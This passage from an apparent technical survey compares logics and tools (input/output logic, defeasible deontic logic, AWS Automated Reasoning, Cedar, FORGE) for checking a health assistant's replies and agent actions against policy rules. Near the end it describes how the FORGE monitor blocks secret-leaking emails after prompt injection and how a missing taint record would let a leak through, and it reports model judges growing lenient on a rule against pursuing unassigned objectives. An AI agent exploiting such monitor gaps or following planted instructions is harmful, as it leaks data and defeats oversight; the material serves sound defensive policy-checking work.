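The maxfamily contains one set, {R2, R3}, whose output is w and its consequences, so the assistant must add the warning. Steen's program rio gives the corresponding answer for Chisholm's original example, that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. When rules conflict, there can be several maximal sets, and the program then needs a policy for combining their outputs.

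The result no longer includes R1. Steen points out that constrained output omits obligations that the facts violate, even though they are in principle still in force. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* cites an earlier objection to such solutions, which uses the example of a holiday cottage that ought to have no fence. If the presence of a fence stops a program from deriving that there should be none, the program cannot record the violation.

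A checker that relied on constrained output alone would require the assistant to add the warning, but would leave R1 out of the audit log. It would produce the same result for a user to whom R1 didn't apply. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) notes that an apparent violation may be an exception, and calls for a mechanism to handle both readings.

So the checker has to look for violations separately. Comparing simple-minded output with the facts works for R1 to R3, but in the "lowest dose" version that output contains everything, so every rule would appear broken. A safer method is to test each pair on its own and count a rule as broken if its condition follows from the facts and the facts rule out what it requires. The report for the ibuprofen reply would then be "R1 broken; warning due", with the two halves coming from different calculations.

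Constrained output also treats the facts as fixed, which Makinson and van der Torre themselves question. They suggest that when the output is internally consistent and conflicts only with the facts, a program should perhaps cut back the output if the facts are unalterable, but not if somebody can still change them.

That distinction matters for a guard that checks drafts. Once the user has read the dose, it is too late to apply "state no dose" to that reply, and the right remedy is to add the warning. If the reply is still a draft, the assistant can delete the dose. But if the guard passed on both results of simple-minded output, "state no dose" and "add the warning", an assistant that followed them would produce a reply with a warning and no dose, which breaks R3. For a draft, the guard should calculate the obligations without d among the facts. Reusable output then gives "no dose" and "no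 warning".

### One rule or two

The wording of a rule can change which requirements still apply after a violation. Suppose the company also wants the assistant to avoid brand names, and replaces R1 with "State no dose and no brand name." When the assistant states a dose, constrained output drops the whole rule, including the ban on brand names. If the company had written the two bans as separate rules, constrained output would have dropped only the ban on doses.

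Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this is "cutting too deeply", and consider a repair. Before calculating anything, the program could split every rule with several requirements into rules with one requirement each. But splitting has a cost when a later rule reverses one of the requirements. Suppose the company extends R2 so that an assistant that states a dose must also name the brand, to help the user find the right packet:

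| Follow-up rule | "No dose and no brand name" as one rule | The same bans as two rules |
|---|---|---|
| If you state a dose, add the warning. | Add the warning. | Add the warning and name no brand. |
| If you state a dose, add the warning and name the brand. | Add the warning and name the brand. | Either name no brand, or add the warning and name the brand. |

In the first row, splitting preserves the ban on brand names. In the second, the preserved ban conflicts with the new instruction, so the program finds two maximal sets instead of one. Makinson and van der Torre's cottage example, with a dog, a fence and a warning sign, has the same structure. They say splitting "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it suits every rule of this form.

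A company can reduce the problem by putting only one requirement in each rule when it drafts the policy. Testing then reveals the conflict in the second row, and someone can state whether the follow-up rule was meant to lift the ban. A team that formalises a statute has less freedom, because the legislature has already decided which requirements share a sentence.

Scoring each rule separately also makes the result depend on wording. If "State no dose and no brand name" is one rule with a weight of 5, a reply that states a dose gets a penalty of 5, and adding a brand name doesn't increase it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* prevents this by allowing each obligation or prohibition only one simple content, so its language can't express the combined ban. The restriction is partly inspired by Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that understood each command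 as having a single goal. The restriction also blocks Ross's inference, because the language can't express an obligation to do one thing or another.

### The cost of constrained output

Constrained output takes more computation than the four unconstrained operations, for which testing an obligation is coNP-complete. Constraints move the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, because the program has to search through sets of rules and solve coNP problems for each set. Steen's procedure starts with the full policy and removes one rule at a time whenever the output conflicts with the facts. For n rules, it may have to check 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 rules and too many to check for 300.

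The calculation is slowest when each rule on its own conflicts with the facts, meaning the assistant has broken every rule in the policy. A typical bad reply breaks one or two, and Steen expects better search methods to make the calculation faster in practice.

The procedure as printed also keeps some sets that aren't maximal, which could cause errors in a reimplementation. For the ibuprofen reply, it keeps the set containing only R3 as well as the set containing R2 and R3. R3 alone yields nothing, so a program that accepted only the obligations common to all the sets would derive no obligation to warn. The rio program presumably discards the smaller sets, since it gets Chisholm's example right.

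Constrained output is harder to audit than the basic operations. With the basic operations, a program can justify an obligation by a chain of small steps, such as strengthening the input, and an auditor can check each step. Steen reports that constrained output has no known proof theory, so the auditor has no such steps to check and would have to repeat the consistency checks on the sets of rules.

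Strengthening the input causes the trouble, because it turns "Never state a dose" into "Given a dose, state no dose". Makinson and van der Torre considered removing this step altogether but rejected that as "very heavy-handed". Without it, R1 would no longer cover specific situations such as a question from a pregnant user.

*Rational Monotony in I O Logic* replaces the step with a weaker one. Under rational monotony in its usual form, a rule still applies in a more specific situation unless the rules already exclude that situation. R1 would then cover the pregnant user, but not a reply that already contains a dose, because R1 itself excludes such replies. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* starts from default logic, which handles conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. Each line of a proof records what must and must not be derivable for the rules used so far to apply,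 so an auditor can check the proof locally.

### Logics that rank the violations

Logics that rank worlds from better to worse were designed for situations like this one. Suppose a reply ranks below another if it breaks every rule the other breaks and at least one more. A reply with neither dose nor warning ranks highest, and a dose with the warning ranks above a dose without it. "Given a dose, the warning is obligatory" is true because the best replies with a dose include the warning. R1 also remains true, because the best reply overall contains no dose. Breaking R1 doesn't make every conclusion derivable, and no rule disappears. However, these logics have trouble deriving what the assistant must do now from the conditional obligation.

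*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* uses a more elaborate ranking, in which a more specific rule can override a general one if their requirements conflict. R2 can't override R1, because a reply can omit the dose and still include the warning. "If you state a dose, state the lowest one" does conflict with R1, so a further test is needed to keep it from counting as an exception. Under this test, a rule can't override another if its condition contradicts what the other requires. The lowest-dose rule fails because it applies only when a reply states a dose, which R1 forbids, so stating even the lowest dose still breaks R1.

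José Carmo and Andrew Jones spent 25 years revising a system that was meant to handle contrary-to-duty rules, and it still has odd consequences. Kjos-Hanssen derived one from their latest version, published in 2022, and checked the proof in Lean. A student, James, can get an A, B, C, D or F in an exam:

1. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. In either case, his grade ought to be "A or C", because the system ignores alternatives that a case rules out.
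3. The system combines the two cases. If his grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. James can't get an A. The obligation still applies to the grades B, C and D, since he can meet it with a C.
5. He therefore ought to get a C, even though he could get a B.

The second step resembles Ross's inference, since it turns "A" into "A or C". Basic output comes close to the same result if the two conditionals in the first step are its rules. Reasoning by cases from the fact that James's grade is B, C or D yields the obligation "A or C". Constrained output keeps this obligation because it is consistent with the facts, and James can now meet it only by getting a C.

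Kjos-Hanssen also classified everything the strongest 1997 version of the system can represent. Apart from two trivial cases, it can represent only situations with exactly one forbidden world, where the only obligation is to avoid that world. The letters d and w allow four possible replies, and R1 rules out two of them, so that version can't represent even R1.

These systems may also be harder for language models to use. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had two models translate 103 arguments into four logics. A theorem prover checked the results, and the models could revise failed attempts up to three times. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, producing a valid explanation for 77.67% of the arguments. The two logics designed for contrary-to-duty rules, one of them a version of Carmo and Jones's, led to more malformed formulas.

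Both models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. The arguments came mostly from bioethics and everyday reasoning and didn't focus on broken rules, so the results reflect how easily models can write each logic. A team that chose standard deontic logic because models write it more easily would still have to keep Chisholm's combination of rules out of its policy.

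## What each approach does when rules conflict or have exceptions

A woman writes that her father has chest pain and that there is aspirin in the house. R4 requires the assistant to state the first-aid dose, and R1 forbids it from stating any dose. The assistant hasn't replied yet, so it hasn't broken either rule, but any reply will break one of them.

### Contradictory rules in a solver

Suppose the company enters both rules into Amazon's service, with one variable for whether the assistant may state a dose:

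```
(not doseAllowed)
(=> emergency doseAllowed)
```

If the conversation mentions an emergency, no assignment of values makes the rules and the premise all true, so the service returns IMPOSSIBLE. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a quality report that flags conflicting rules after each build, so the company can find the problem before an emergency comes up. In its example, one rule makes every full-time employee eligible for leave and another excludes anyone with six months' service or less, so a full-time employee of three months is both eligible and ineligible.

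AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which requests a conflict affects. The troubleshooting guide limits the IMPOSSIBLE results to requests that involve the conflicting rules, but *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* says a conflict affects all requests. The narrower account fits the logic better, but it leaves out a worse effect. The two lines above together imply `(not emergency)`. If a user describes some symptoms without saying how serious they are, and the chatbot replies "This is not an emergency", the result should be VALID by AWS's definitions, even though that conclusion follows only from a drafting mistake.

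The contradiction disappears if the company uses two variables, `doseForbidden` and `doseRequired`, because both can be true. The solver can then prove that the policy both forbids and requires the dose, which is accurate. But nothing alerts the company to the conflict unless someone adds a rule that the two variables can't both be true.

### Writing each exception into the conditions

AWS tells authors not to rank rules, so the company has to write the exceptions for emergencies and clinicians into R1's conditions:

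```
(=> (and (not emergency) (not verifiedClinician)) (not doseAllowed))
(=> emergency doseAllowed)
(=> verifiedClinician doseAllowed)
```

Every combination of emergency and clinician now gives exactly one answer, so the rules no longer need ranking. A reader can also tell when R1 applies from R1 alone, without a separate list of priorities.

Editing rules to resolve a conflict can lose information. AWS's troubleshooting guide, for example, merges two conflicting leave rules into one that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the statement that newer employees are not eligible, so the solver can no longer prove the chatbot wrong if it tells a newer employee they can take leave. Narrowing the rule that grants leave and keeping the exclusion would be safer.

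Each exception also has to be added to every rule it affects. If emergencies lift all ten of the company's prohibitions, someone has to edit ten rules, and a second exception means ten more edits. AWS recommends an intermediate variable for conditions that several rules share. The company could define `restrictionsLifted` once, use it in all ten prohibitions and later change only the definition. This works as long as the same exceptions apply to all ten.

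Exceptions to exceptions are harder. Suppose the company decides that the assistant must not state a dose for a child (k), even in an emergency, unless a paramedic is on the line (p). Leaving clinicians aside, the conditions change like this:

| Policy | Forbid a dose when | Require a dose when |
|---|---|---|
| Doses only in an emergency | ¬e | e |
| …but never for a child | ¬e ∨ k | e ∧ ¬k |
| …unless a paramedic is on the line | ¬e ∨ (k ∧ ¬p) | e ∧ (¬k ∨ p) |

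Each addition is a few words of English but changes both formulas. AWS lets customers describe such changes in plain words and have software rewrite the rules, though somebody still has to review every rewritten formula. One of its sample instructions is to add an exception because some rules are too strict for emergencies.

### Two consistent parts of one policy

In input/output logic, the company can leave R1 and R4 as they are. The four basic operations can't handle the conflict, but constrained output can. In an emergency, it has a choice of which rule to drop. With reusable output, it finds two maximal sets of rules:

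| Rules kept | Obligations |
|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | State no dose, and leave the warning out. |
| R2, R3, R4 | State the dose, and add the warning. |

Steen gives two standard ways to combine the results from different maximal sets. Skeptical output contains only what every set yields, and credulous output contains whatever at least one set yields.

Skeptical output requires neither the dose nor its omission, but it does require the reply to contain the warning if and only if it contains a dose, because both sets imply this. The assistant may therefore follow either row of the table but may not mix them. With simple-minded output, which doesn't apply R2 and R3 to a dose that is merely required or forbidden, the skeptical output contains only logical truths.

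Credulous output contains "state the dose", "state no dose", "add the warning" and "leave the warning out". It doesn't explode, because the program pools the two outputs without drawing further conclusions from the pool. But an assistant that picked instructions freely from the pool could state the dose and leave out the warning, a reply that both sets of obligations rule out. The program should therefore present the two sets as alternatives.

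*A logic for default deontic reasoning* defends the credulous approach because a skeptical reasoner discards viable obligations too early. This argument is persuasive for the assistant, since skeptical output would let it say nothing about the aspirin. An auditor has more reason to prefer skeptical output, because it would be unfair to fault the assistant for choosing either row when the company gave it incompatible orders, but a dose without a warning is a fault whichever order it followed. Before release, a policy team could use credulous output to find conflicts by looking for any obligation that appears along with its opposite.

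Neither method favours R4 over R1. The company has to add that preference.

### Rules that hold unless something defeats them

Defeasible logic can express such preferences. In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences (2012)*, a theory contains facts, rules and a superiority relation. A strict rule's conclusion always holds when its condition does, but contrary evidence can defeat a defeasible rule, which is written with ⇒. The superiority relation, written >, specifies which of two conflicting rules overrides the other, and it cannot contain cycles.

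Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use a version with obligations and permissions. In this defeasible deontic logic, a ⇒O x means that x is obligatory by default when a holds, and ⇒P does the same for permissions. Three of the company's rules would look like this:

```
R1:    ⇒O ¬d
R4:  e ⇒O d
R5:  c ⇒P d
R4 > R1,  R5 > R1
```

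To find out whether the assistant must state the dose, a program reasons as follows:

1. R4 supports the obligation, and its condition holds because e is a fact.
2. R1 supports the opposite. It has no condition, so it also applies.
3. The obligation survives only if each opposing rule either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule on the obligation's side. R4 is stronger than R1, so R1 loses.
4. The program concludes O(d): the assistant must state the dose.

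If the company deletes "R4 > R1", the program derives neither O(d) nor O(¬d). Governatori and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, the program derives neither an obligation to enter nor an obligation to stay out.

R2 doesn't yet require the warning, because its condition is d and the program has derived only O(d). But conditions can include obligations, so the company could add the rule O(d) ⇒O w, which makes the warning obligatory whenever the dose is. The company can choose this rule by rule, whereas the choice between simple-minded and reusable output applies to the whole policy.

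R5 has to be a permission for the exception to work properly. Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that permits them. If someone writes the exception as an obligation and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. Similarly, if R5 were an obligation, the assistant would have to state a dose to every clinician, including one who only asked about side effects.

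The method is fast. Its computation time is proportional to the size of the policy, because the program compares opposing rules directly, whereas constrained output searches through sets of rules. But the superiority relation settles only conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions, such as d and ¬d. "Reply in one word" and "Explain how to take the tablets" also conflict, but the program won't detect this unless somebody specifies that one word can't be an explanation.

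An unresolved conflict can also serve as a signal. Waldner and colleagues rank a robot arm's permission above a prohibition, so a green sign lets the arm push a cube into an otherwise forbidden square. A red sign makes that move obligatory, but they don't rank this rule against the prohibition. Another rule makes the robot stop moving when it is permitted both to enter the square and to stay out. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm. For an assistant whose user is worried about chest pain, the equivalent would be telling her to call an ambulance and alerting a human at the company.

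### Prohibitions that always win, and rules about rules

In Cedar, a prohibition overrides every permission, so people who write Cedar policies are in much the same position as users of Amazon's solver. A new permission can never weaken an existing prohibition, which protects against careless additions, but whoever maintains the prohibition has to edit it for each exception.

AgenticRei states priorities as separate rules about rules. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to export a dataset. Put into plain words, the policy has three parts:

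```
Prohibition A:  No agent may export a regulated dataset.
Permission B:   An agent may export one if the compliance authority
                named in this policy issued its credential.
Priority:       B over A.
```

An agent with the right credential may export the data, as an exception to the company's ban on exporting it. If the agent has no credential, or one from another issuer, the exception doesn't apply and the ban stops the export. The company can add the exception and give it priority without changing the ban.

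A Cedar author could add an `unless` clause to A that names the trusted issuer, and the engine would allow and refuse the same exports. Joshi and colleagues' claim that engines with flat lists of rules can't express this policy therefore seems too strong, at least for the decisions the policy produces. AgenticRei adds a priority with its own name, so an auditor can look up which priority settled a disputed export, and the company can restrict who may change it.

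The prototype only simulates the credential check, by comparing the issuer's name with a list. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that Rei has no tool for checking a policy for conflicts before anyone uses it. So the company has to find a conflict before it can write the priority that resolves it.

### Do priorities depend on truth values?

Ranking norms by priority might seem to favour the view that norms are neither true nor false. If "no dose is allowed" and "a dose is allowed" contradict each other, ranking one above the other doesn't make both true. Anyone who treats norms as true or false statements therefore needs another way to allow for exceptions.

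The obvious way to handle exceptions is to rank worlds from better to worse, but the simplest ranking has an absurd consequence. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* uses John Horty's example of table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to. The first rule is true if nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall. The second is true if people do so in the best worlds with asparagus. Together, the rules imply that the best worlds overall contain no asparagus, so nobody ought to serve it to you. In the same way, R1 and R4 imply that there ought to be no emergency, which sounds harmless only because emergencies are bad anyway.

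The paper avoids this by ranking worlds separately by how normal they are and how good they are. Following the more specific rule then no longer counts as breaking the general one, so eating asparagus by hand is as good as eating other food with a fork. R4 would override R1 automatically, since "in an emergency" is narrower than "in any case".

That saves the company from writing a ranking, but the company may have meant R1 to hold without exception. Specificity also can't settle a conflict between a rule for clinicians and a rule for children's doses, because neither condition is narrower than the other.

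So people who give norms truth values can have priorities too. The important difference is whether a new rule can make a program withdraw an earlier conclusion, and both camps have systems of each kind:

| | A new rule never removes a conclusion | A new rule can remove a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms with truth values** | standard deontic logic | the system with two rankings |
| **Norms without truth values** | the four basic output operations | constrained output |

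Amazon's solver also belongs in the left-hand column, although its rules are norm-propositions. Once R1 implies "no dose", adding R4 can't cancel that conclusion, so the author has to edit R1. Under the approaches in the right-hand column, R4 can cancel that conclusion without any change to R1. "This policy ranks R4 above R1" is a norm-proposition, which someone can check against the document. The company decides the ranking itself, and that decision would be the same whichever theory of norms the company accepted.

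### Conflicts in published specifications

R1 and R4 are easy to compare in a policy of five rules, but in a long document conflicting rules may be many pages apart. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for such conflicts in the 18 August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They extracted 405 rules and grouped those that concern similar behaviour. They compared rules only within the same authority level, because the Model Spec gives each section one of five levels and rules from a higher level take precedence.

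A language model, Claude Opus 5, examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no reply could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the problem. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five:

| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. | Change nothing the user didn't ask to change. | Code for use should run. |
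| Local law requires the assistant to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission. | Obey local law. | Tell the user about legally required omissions. |
| A program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". | Translate without comment. | Point out false premises. |
| A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery. | State clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong. | Help with fiction without imposing a point of view. |
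| A parent describes putting a child at risk and adds, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." | The assistant may be polite to avoid making some concerns worse. | Don't flatter the user. |

The conflicts over code and local law look real. The parent case is weaker, because its first rule is only a permission. An assistant that doesn't use that permission breaks neither rule, so the case doesn't meet Xie and colleagues' definition of an inconsistency. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. The company has since reorganised the document, so some of these passages may have changed.

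The search method made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the entire document and simply asked for conflicts, it reported 16, and none was valid. When they gave it the same groups of rules but didn't require the supporting arguments, it reported 221, and three were valid. In most of the false reports, an exception or example elsewhere in the document already resolved the conflict.

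A team that only checks each new rule against the existing ones may also miss conflicts. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure (2026)* tested this on a set of rules for AI-written code. Two models had to name the existing rules that conflicted with a new one. Both missed a real conflict in all five attempts, perhaps because the two rules had no words in common. Of 11 deliberately opposed pairs, one model found nine and the other found five.

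Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when principles conflict in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four companies answered, and their answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

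The team then had three of the twelve models judge whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five. If two of the Model Spec's principles conflict, every answer may violate one of them. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some requests, for example, asked for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. Answering them broke the safety principles, and refusing broke the instruction to assume that users mean well.

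These percentages don't measure how often the specification contradicts itself. The count of failures included answers that the judges found ambiguous, and each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of answers. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of their training, and that a conflict stays hidden if all the models resolve it the same way. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

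### Judges that rank rules silently

A model judge that reads R1 and R4 together will return a verdict on the reply about aspirin, but the company may not learn how the judge weighed the rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that other rules affect verdicts even when the policy sets no priorities. In one of their cases, an assistant tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

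Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations, using rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's specification. They compared each judge's verdict on all the rules together with its verdicts on each rule separately. With only two rules, the results disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57, they disagreed in 40% to 80%. Almost all the significant shifts in verdicts on individual rules were towards leniency. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of a safety rule against pursuing unassigned objectives when that rule appeared among the others.

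Carelessness alone doesn't explain this. When Liao and colleagues made the judges give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, but the individual verdicts had changed. Some of that change may be reasonable, since human readers also interpret a rule in light of the rules around it, but a rule the company meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

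Explicit priorities helped. Liao and colleagues had a language model revise the rules to make them less ambiguous, and the two best revisions both added a hierarchy and exemptions. They made about a fifth of the conversations consistent and 4% inconsistent. But a hierarchy isn't sufficient, because the problem also appeared when the judges used OpenAI's original authority levels. The revisions also need human review, because a judge could become perfectly consistent by always ranking R1 above R4, which would mean never telling the woman how much aspirin to give her father.

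## What each approach makes of silence and permission

A user who takes a blood thinner is having a tooth out tomorrow and asks the health assistant whether to skip tonight's tablet. The assistant replies, "Yes, leave it out." That could be dangerous, but none of the five rules covers stopping a medicine. No policy can mention every case, so whoever builds a checker has to decide how it should treat replies that no rule covers.

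A policy can permit whatever it doesn't forbid, or only what some rule allows. Makinson and van der Torre define both kinds of permission and a third for people who change policies.

### Three kinds of permission

In their definitions, G is the set of obligations, written as pairs, and P is the set of explicit permissions. For the health assistant, P contains only R5, the pair (c, d). An action x can be permitted under a condition a in three ways:

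| Permission | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | ¬x is not in out(G, a). | Does no rule forbid this? |
| Forward | x is in the output for a when G is used alone or with one permission from P added as if it were an obligation. | Does an explicit permission cover this? |
| Backward | Adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to G would forbid something that is permitted in the forward sense, under a condition that could arise. | Would a ban on this contradict what we have permitted? |

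Negative permission is enough for someone who only wants to avoid breaking a rule. Forward permission serves citizens who want to know whether they may do something, and the authorities who later judge what they did. Backward permission serves a legislator considering a new prohibition. At the company, the assistant and the auditor need forward permission, and the policy team needs backward permission.

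Forward permission uses explicit permissions one at a time because they don't always combine. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre give the standard example of Alice, who may drink and may drive, but not both at once.

An output operation that derives more obligations leaves fewer things negatively permitted. Under R1 and R3, simple-minded output derives no obligation for the assistant to leave out the pharmacist warning, so adding it is permitted. Reusable output derives that obligation, so adding the warning is forbidden.

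Negative permission is also harder to justify to an auditor than forward permission. A program can support a forward permission by showing the rules it used, but a negative permission depends on there being no derivation of the prohibition. With simple-minded output, the program can at least compute the complete output and show that the prohibition isn't in it.

### A permission that clashes with a prohibition

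This example uses only R1 and R5, with simple-minded output and a verified clinician. If the program treats R5 as an obligation, the output contains d, so a dose is permitted in the forward sense. But R1 puts ¬d in the output for every user, so a dose is not permitted in the negative sense.

The clash also affects permissions that have nothing to do with doses. To work out the clinician's forward permissions, the program combines ¬d from R1 with d from R5. Because these contradict each other, everything follows from them, so publishing her medical history is permitted too.

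Backward permission becomes trivial. A prohibition fails the test if, with the prohibition added, the policy would forbid something that is explicitly permitted. R1 already forbids doses to clinicians, which are explicitly permitted, so every prohibition fails. A policy team that relied on the test would have to reject even a ban on publishing medical histories.

Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) avoids the explosion by giving explicit permissions priority over obligations. It cuts back the obligations with a technique from the theory of belief change, which also inspired constrained output.

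Olszewski and colleagues instead count something as obligatory only if the rules yield it and no forward permission allows the opposite. R5 then cancels R1 for clinicians without any edit to R1. With simple-minded output, however, everything is permitted to clinicians, so every other obligation would lapse too. Olszewski and colleagues also study operations that do not combine incompatible requirements such as d and ¬d. With these operations, only R1 lapses.

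Some of these operations also drop the rule that weakens outputs, a rule that can be risky for permissions. In one of their examples, a medicine is safe only with a second one, and weakening would turn permission to take both into permission to take the first. If R5 permitted "a dose with the pharmacist warning", weakening would likewise produce a permission to state a dose, with no mention of the warning.

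A policy team can test for such clashes before release. Obligations and permissions are cross-coherent if the policy never forbids and permits the same thing under the same condition. De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* that, for a wide family of logics and leaving aside impossible conditions, cross-coherence holds exactly when every forward permission is also a negative permission. R1 and R5 fail this test.

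### The gap that an exception opens

The simplest repair is to limit R1 to people who are not verified clinicians, which turns it into the pair (¬c, ¬d). Whether a dose is permitted now depends on who is asking:

| User | Negative | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified clinician (c) | yes | yes | yes |
| Not a verified clinician (¬c) | no | no | no |
| Status unknown (no facts) | **yes** | no | yes |

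The first two rows match what the company wanted. In the third, the program has no facts about the user, so it can't derive ¬c, and R1 doesn't apply. Simple-minded output yields nothing except logical truths. Reasoning by cases doesn't help, because R1 forbids the dose in only one of the two cases. The old R1 covered this user, so by adding an exception for clinicians, the company also lifted the ban for anyone whose status the program can't derive.

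Negative permission carries over from specific situations to vaguer ones. If no rule forbids stating a dose to a clinician, no rule can forbid stating it when the program has no information about the user, because such a rule would also cover clinicians. Forward permission carries over from vaguer situations to more specific ones, so permission to state a dose to any user covers clinicians, but not the reverse. An assistant often has little information about the user, so forward permission is the safer basis for deciding what it may do.

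The "yes" for backward permission in the last row means the policy team can't bring back the original R1, because a ban that covered all users would contradict R5. It doesn't allow the assistant to state a dose.

### Treating unknown facts as false

The company can close the gap by counting a user as unverified unless its records show a passed licence check. This closed-world assumption is correct here because the company does the verifying itself, so a user with no record of a check really is unverified.

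The assumption is less safe for facts that only the user knows. Someone who doesn't mention a pregnancy may still be pregnant, and a program that assumed otherwise would omit the pregnancy warning. The Nationality Act program made a similar mistake when it treated a foundling's unknown parents as unqualified.

FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, treats every fact it can't derive as false. What a missing fact does therefore depends on the rule:

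```
Deny(a) :- GetDose(a), not Verified(a).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Under the first rule, the health assistant's, FORGE refuses the dose lookup if the record of a licence check is missing. The second rule, from Palumbo and colleagues, stops an agent from sending secrets outside the company after it has read untrusted text. If the monitor failed to record that the agent read such text, `Tainted(a)` is false and the rule doesn't stop the message.

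FORGE links two events whenever the first may have influenced the second. This can add unnecessary links and cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing link can hide a leak.

### When the rules don't settle a claim

Amazon's solver doesn't assume that unknown facts are false. If a claim could be true or false depending on assumptions missing from the input, the solver returns SATISFIABLE, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding*. The result includes one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

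Suppose the company's policy has these two rules, and the chatbot claims that a dose is allowed:

```
(=> verifiedClinician doseAllowed)
(=> (not verifiedClinician) (not doseAllowed))
```

If the conversation doesn't reveal the user's status, the claim is true in a scenario where the user is a verified clinician and false in one where the user isn't. The company can check its records to find out which scenario is real.

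Now suppose the company deletes the first rule and the user is a verified clinician. The result is still SATISFIABLE, but the user is a clinician in both the scenario where the claim is true and the one where it is false. Someone has to add a rule to settle the claim, because the remaining rule doesn't cover clinicians and no further fact about the user would help.

AWS advises developers to compare the two scenarios and find the missing condition. They can then add it to the reply, ask the user about it, or send the reply with a caveat. In one of AWS's examples, parental leave requires a year's service and a form, but the chatbot doesn't mention the form when it tells an employee of two years that they qualify. Adding "if you have submitted the form" would fix that reply. The advice doesn't help with the deleted rule, because no condition is missing in that case.

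SATISFIABLE is still more informative than negative permission, which would let the assistant state a dose in both cases. A model judge that can return only COMPLIANCE or VIOLATION cannot report a gap either. If it applies the five rules as written to the advice about the blood thinner, it will return COMPLIANCE for each one. A company could add a third label, "not covered", and send replies with that label to a human.

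### Choosing a default

A guard has to release or block an action even when the rules don't settle the matter. FORGE applies denials before permissions, and uses the company's default if the rules produce neither.

If the default is to allow, an action goes ahead whenever no rule forbids it, as with negative permission. Explicit permissions then make no difference, so the company could delete R5. If the default is to deny, an action goes ahead only if a rule explicitly permits it and no rule forbids it.

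The other systems treat gaps differently:

| System | A fact is missing | No rule settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| The four output operations | Rules that need the fact don't apply. | No obligation, so the action is negatively permitted |
| Cedar | It skips rules it can't evaluate. | Deny |
| FORGE | It treats the fact as false. | The company's default |
| Amazon's solver | It leaves the fact open. | SATISFIABLE |

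In this example, Cedar's default denial makes up for the rules it skips. If a request lacks the field for verified clinicians, Cedar can't evaluate either the prohibition or the permission, so it skips both and denies the dose lookup.

Default deny suits tool calls. The company knows which tools the agent has and can list the calls the agent needs. If somebody connects a new tool, the agent can't use it until the company writes a permission. A refused agent can often find another way to finish its task, but a wrongly allowed call may send an email that nobody can take back.

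The same default would block most replies if it applied to everything a chat assistant writes. The only permission in the health assistant's policy is R5, so the assistant could state a dose to a clinician, but it couldn't greet her or tell anyone that ibuprofen reduces pain. The company could add a broad permission to answer questions about medicines, but this would also permit the advice to skip the blood thinner, and the policy would in effect return to default allow for those questions.

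Default allow permits harmful actions that nobody foresaw. The company can forbid advice to stop taking a medicine once it recognizes the danger, but by then the assistant may already have given that advice.

### The cost of each default

The available measurements give some idea of the drawbacks of the two defaults, though they don't compare them under otherwise identical rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on an agent that could read files and send emails. The first consisted of permissions to read files up to the agent's clearance level and to email people whose clearance was at least as high as its own. Such a policy protects files only if everything else is denied. The second allowed all reading but prohibited emails that combined untrusted input with secrets.

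Both policies stopped the planted instructions in all five trials of each configuration, and the agent always completed the harmless task of emailing a colleague a summary of an internal report. A policy author would expect that kind of request, so the test gives little information about how often either policy would block an unusual but legitimate one.

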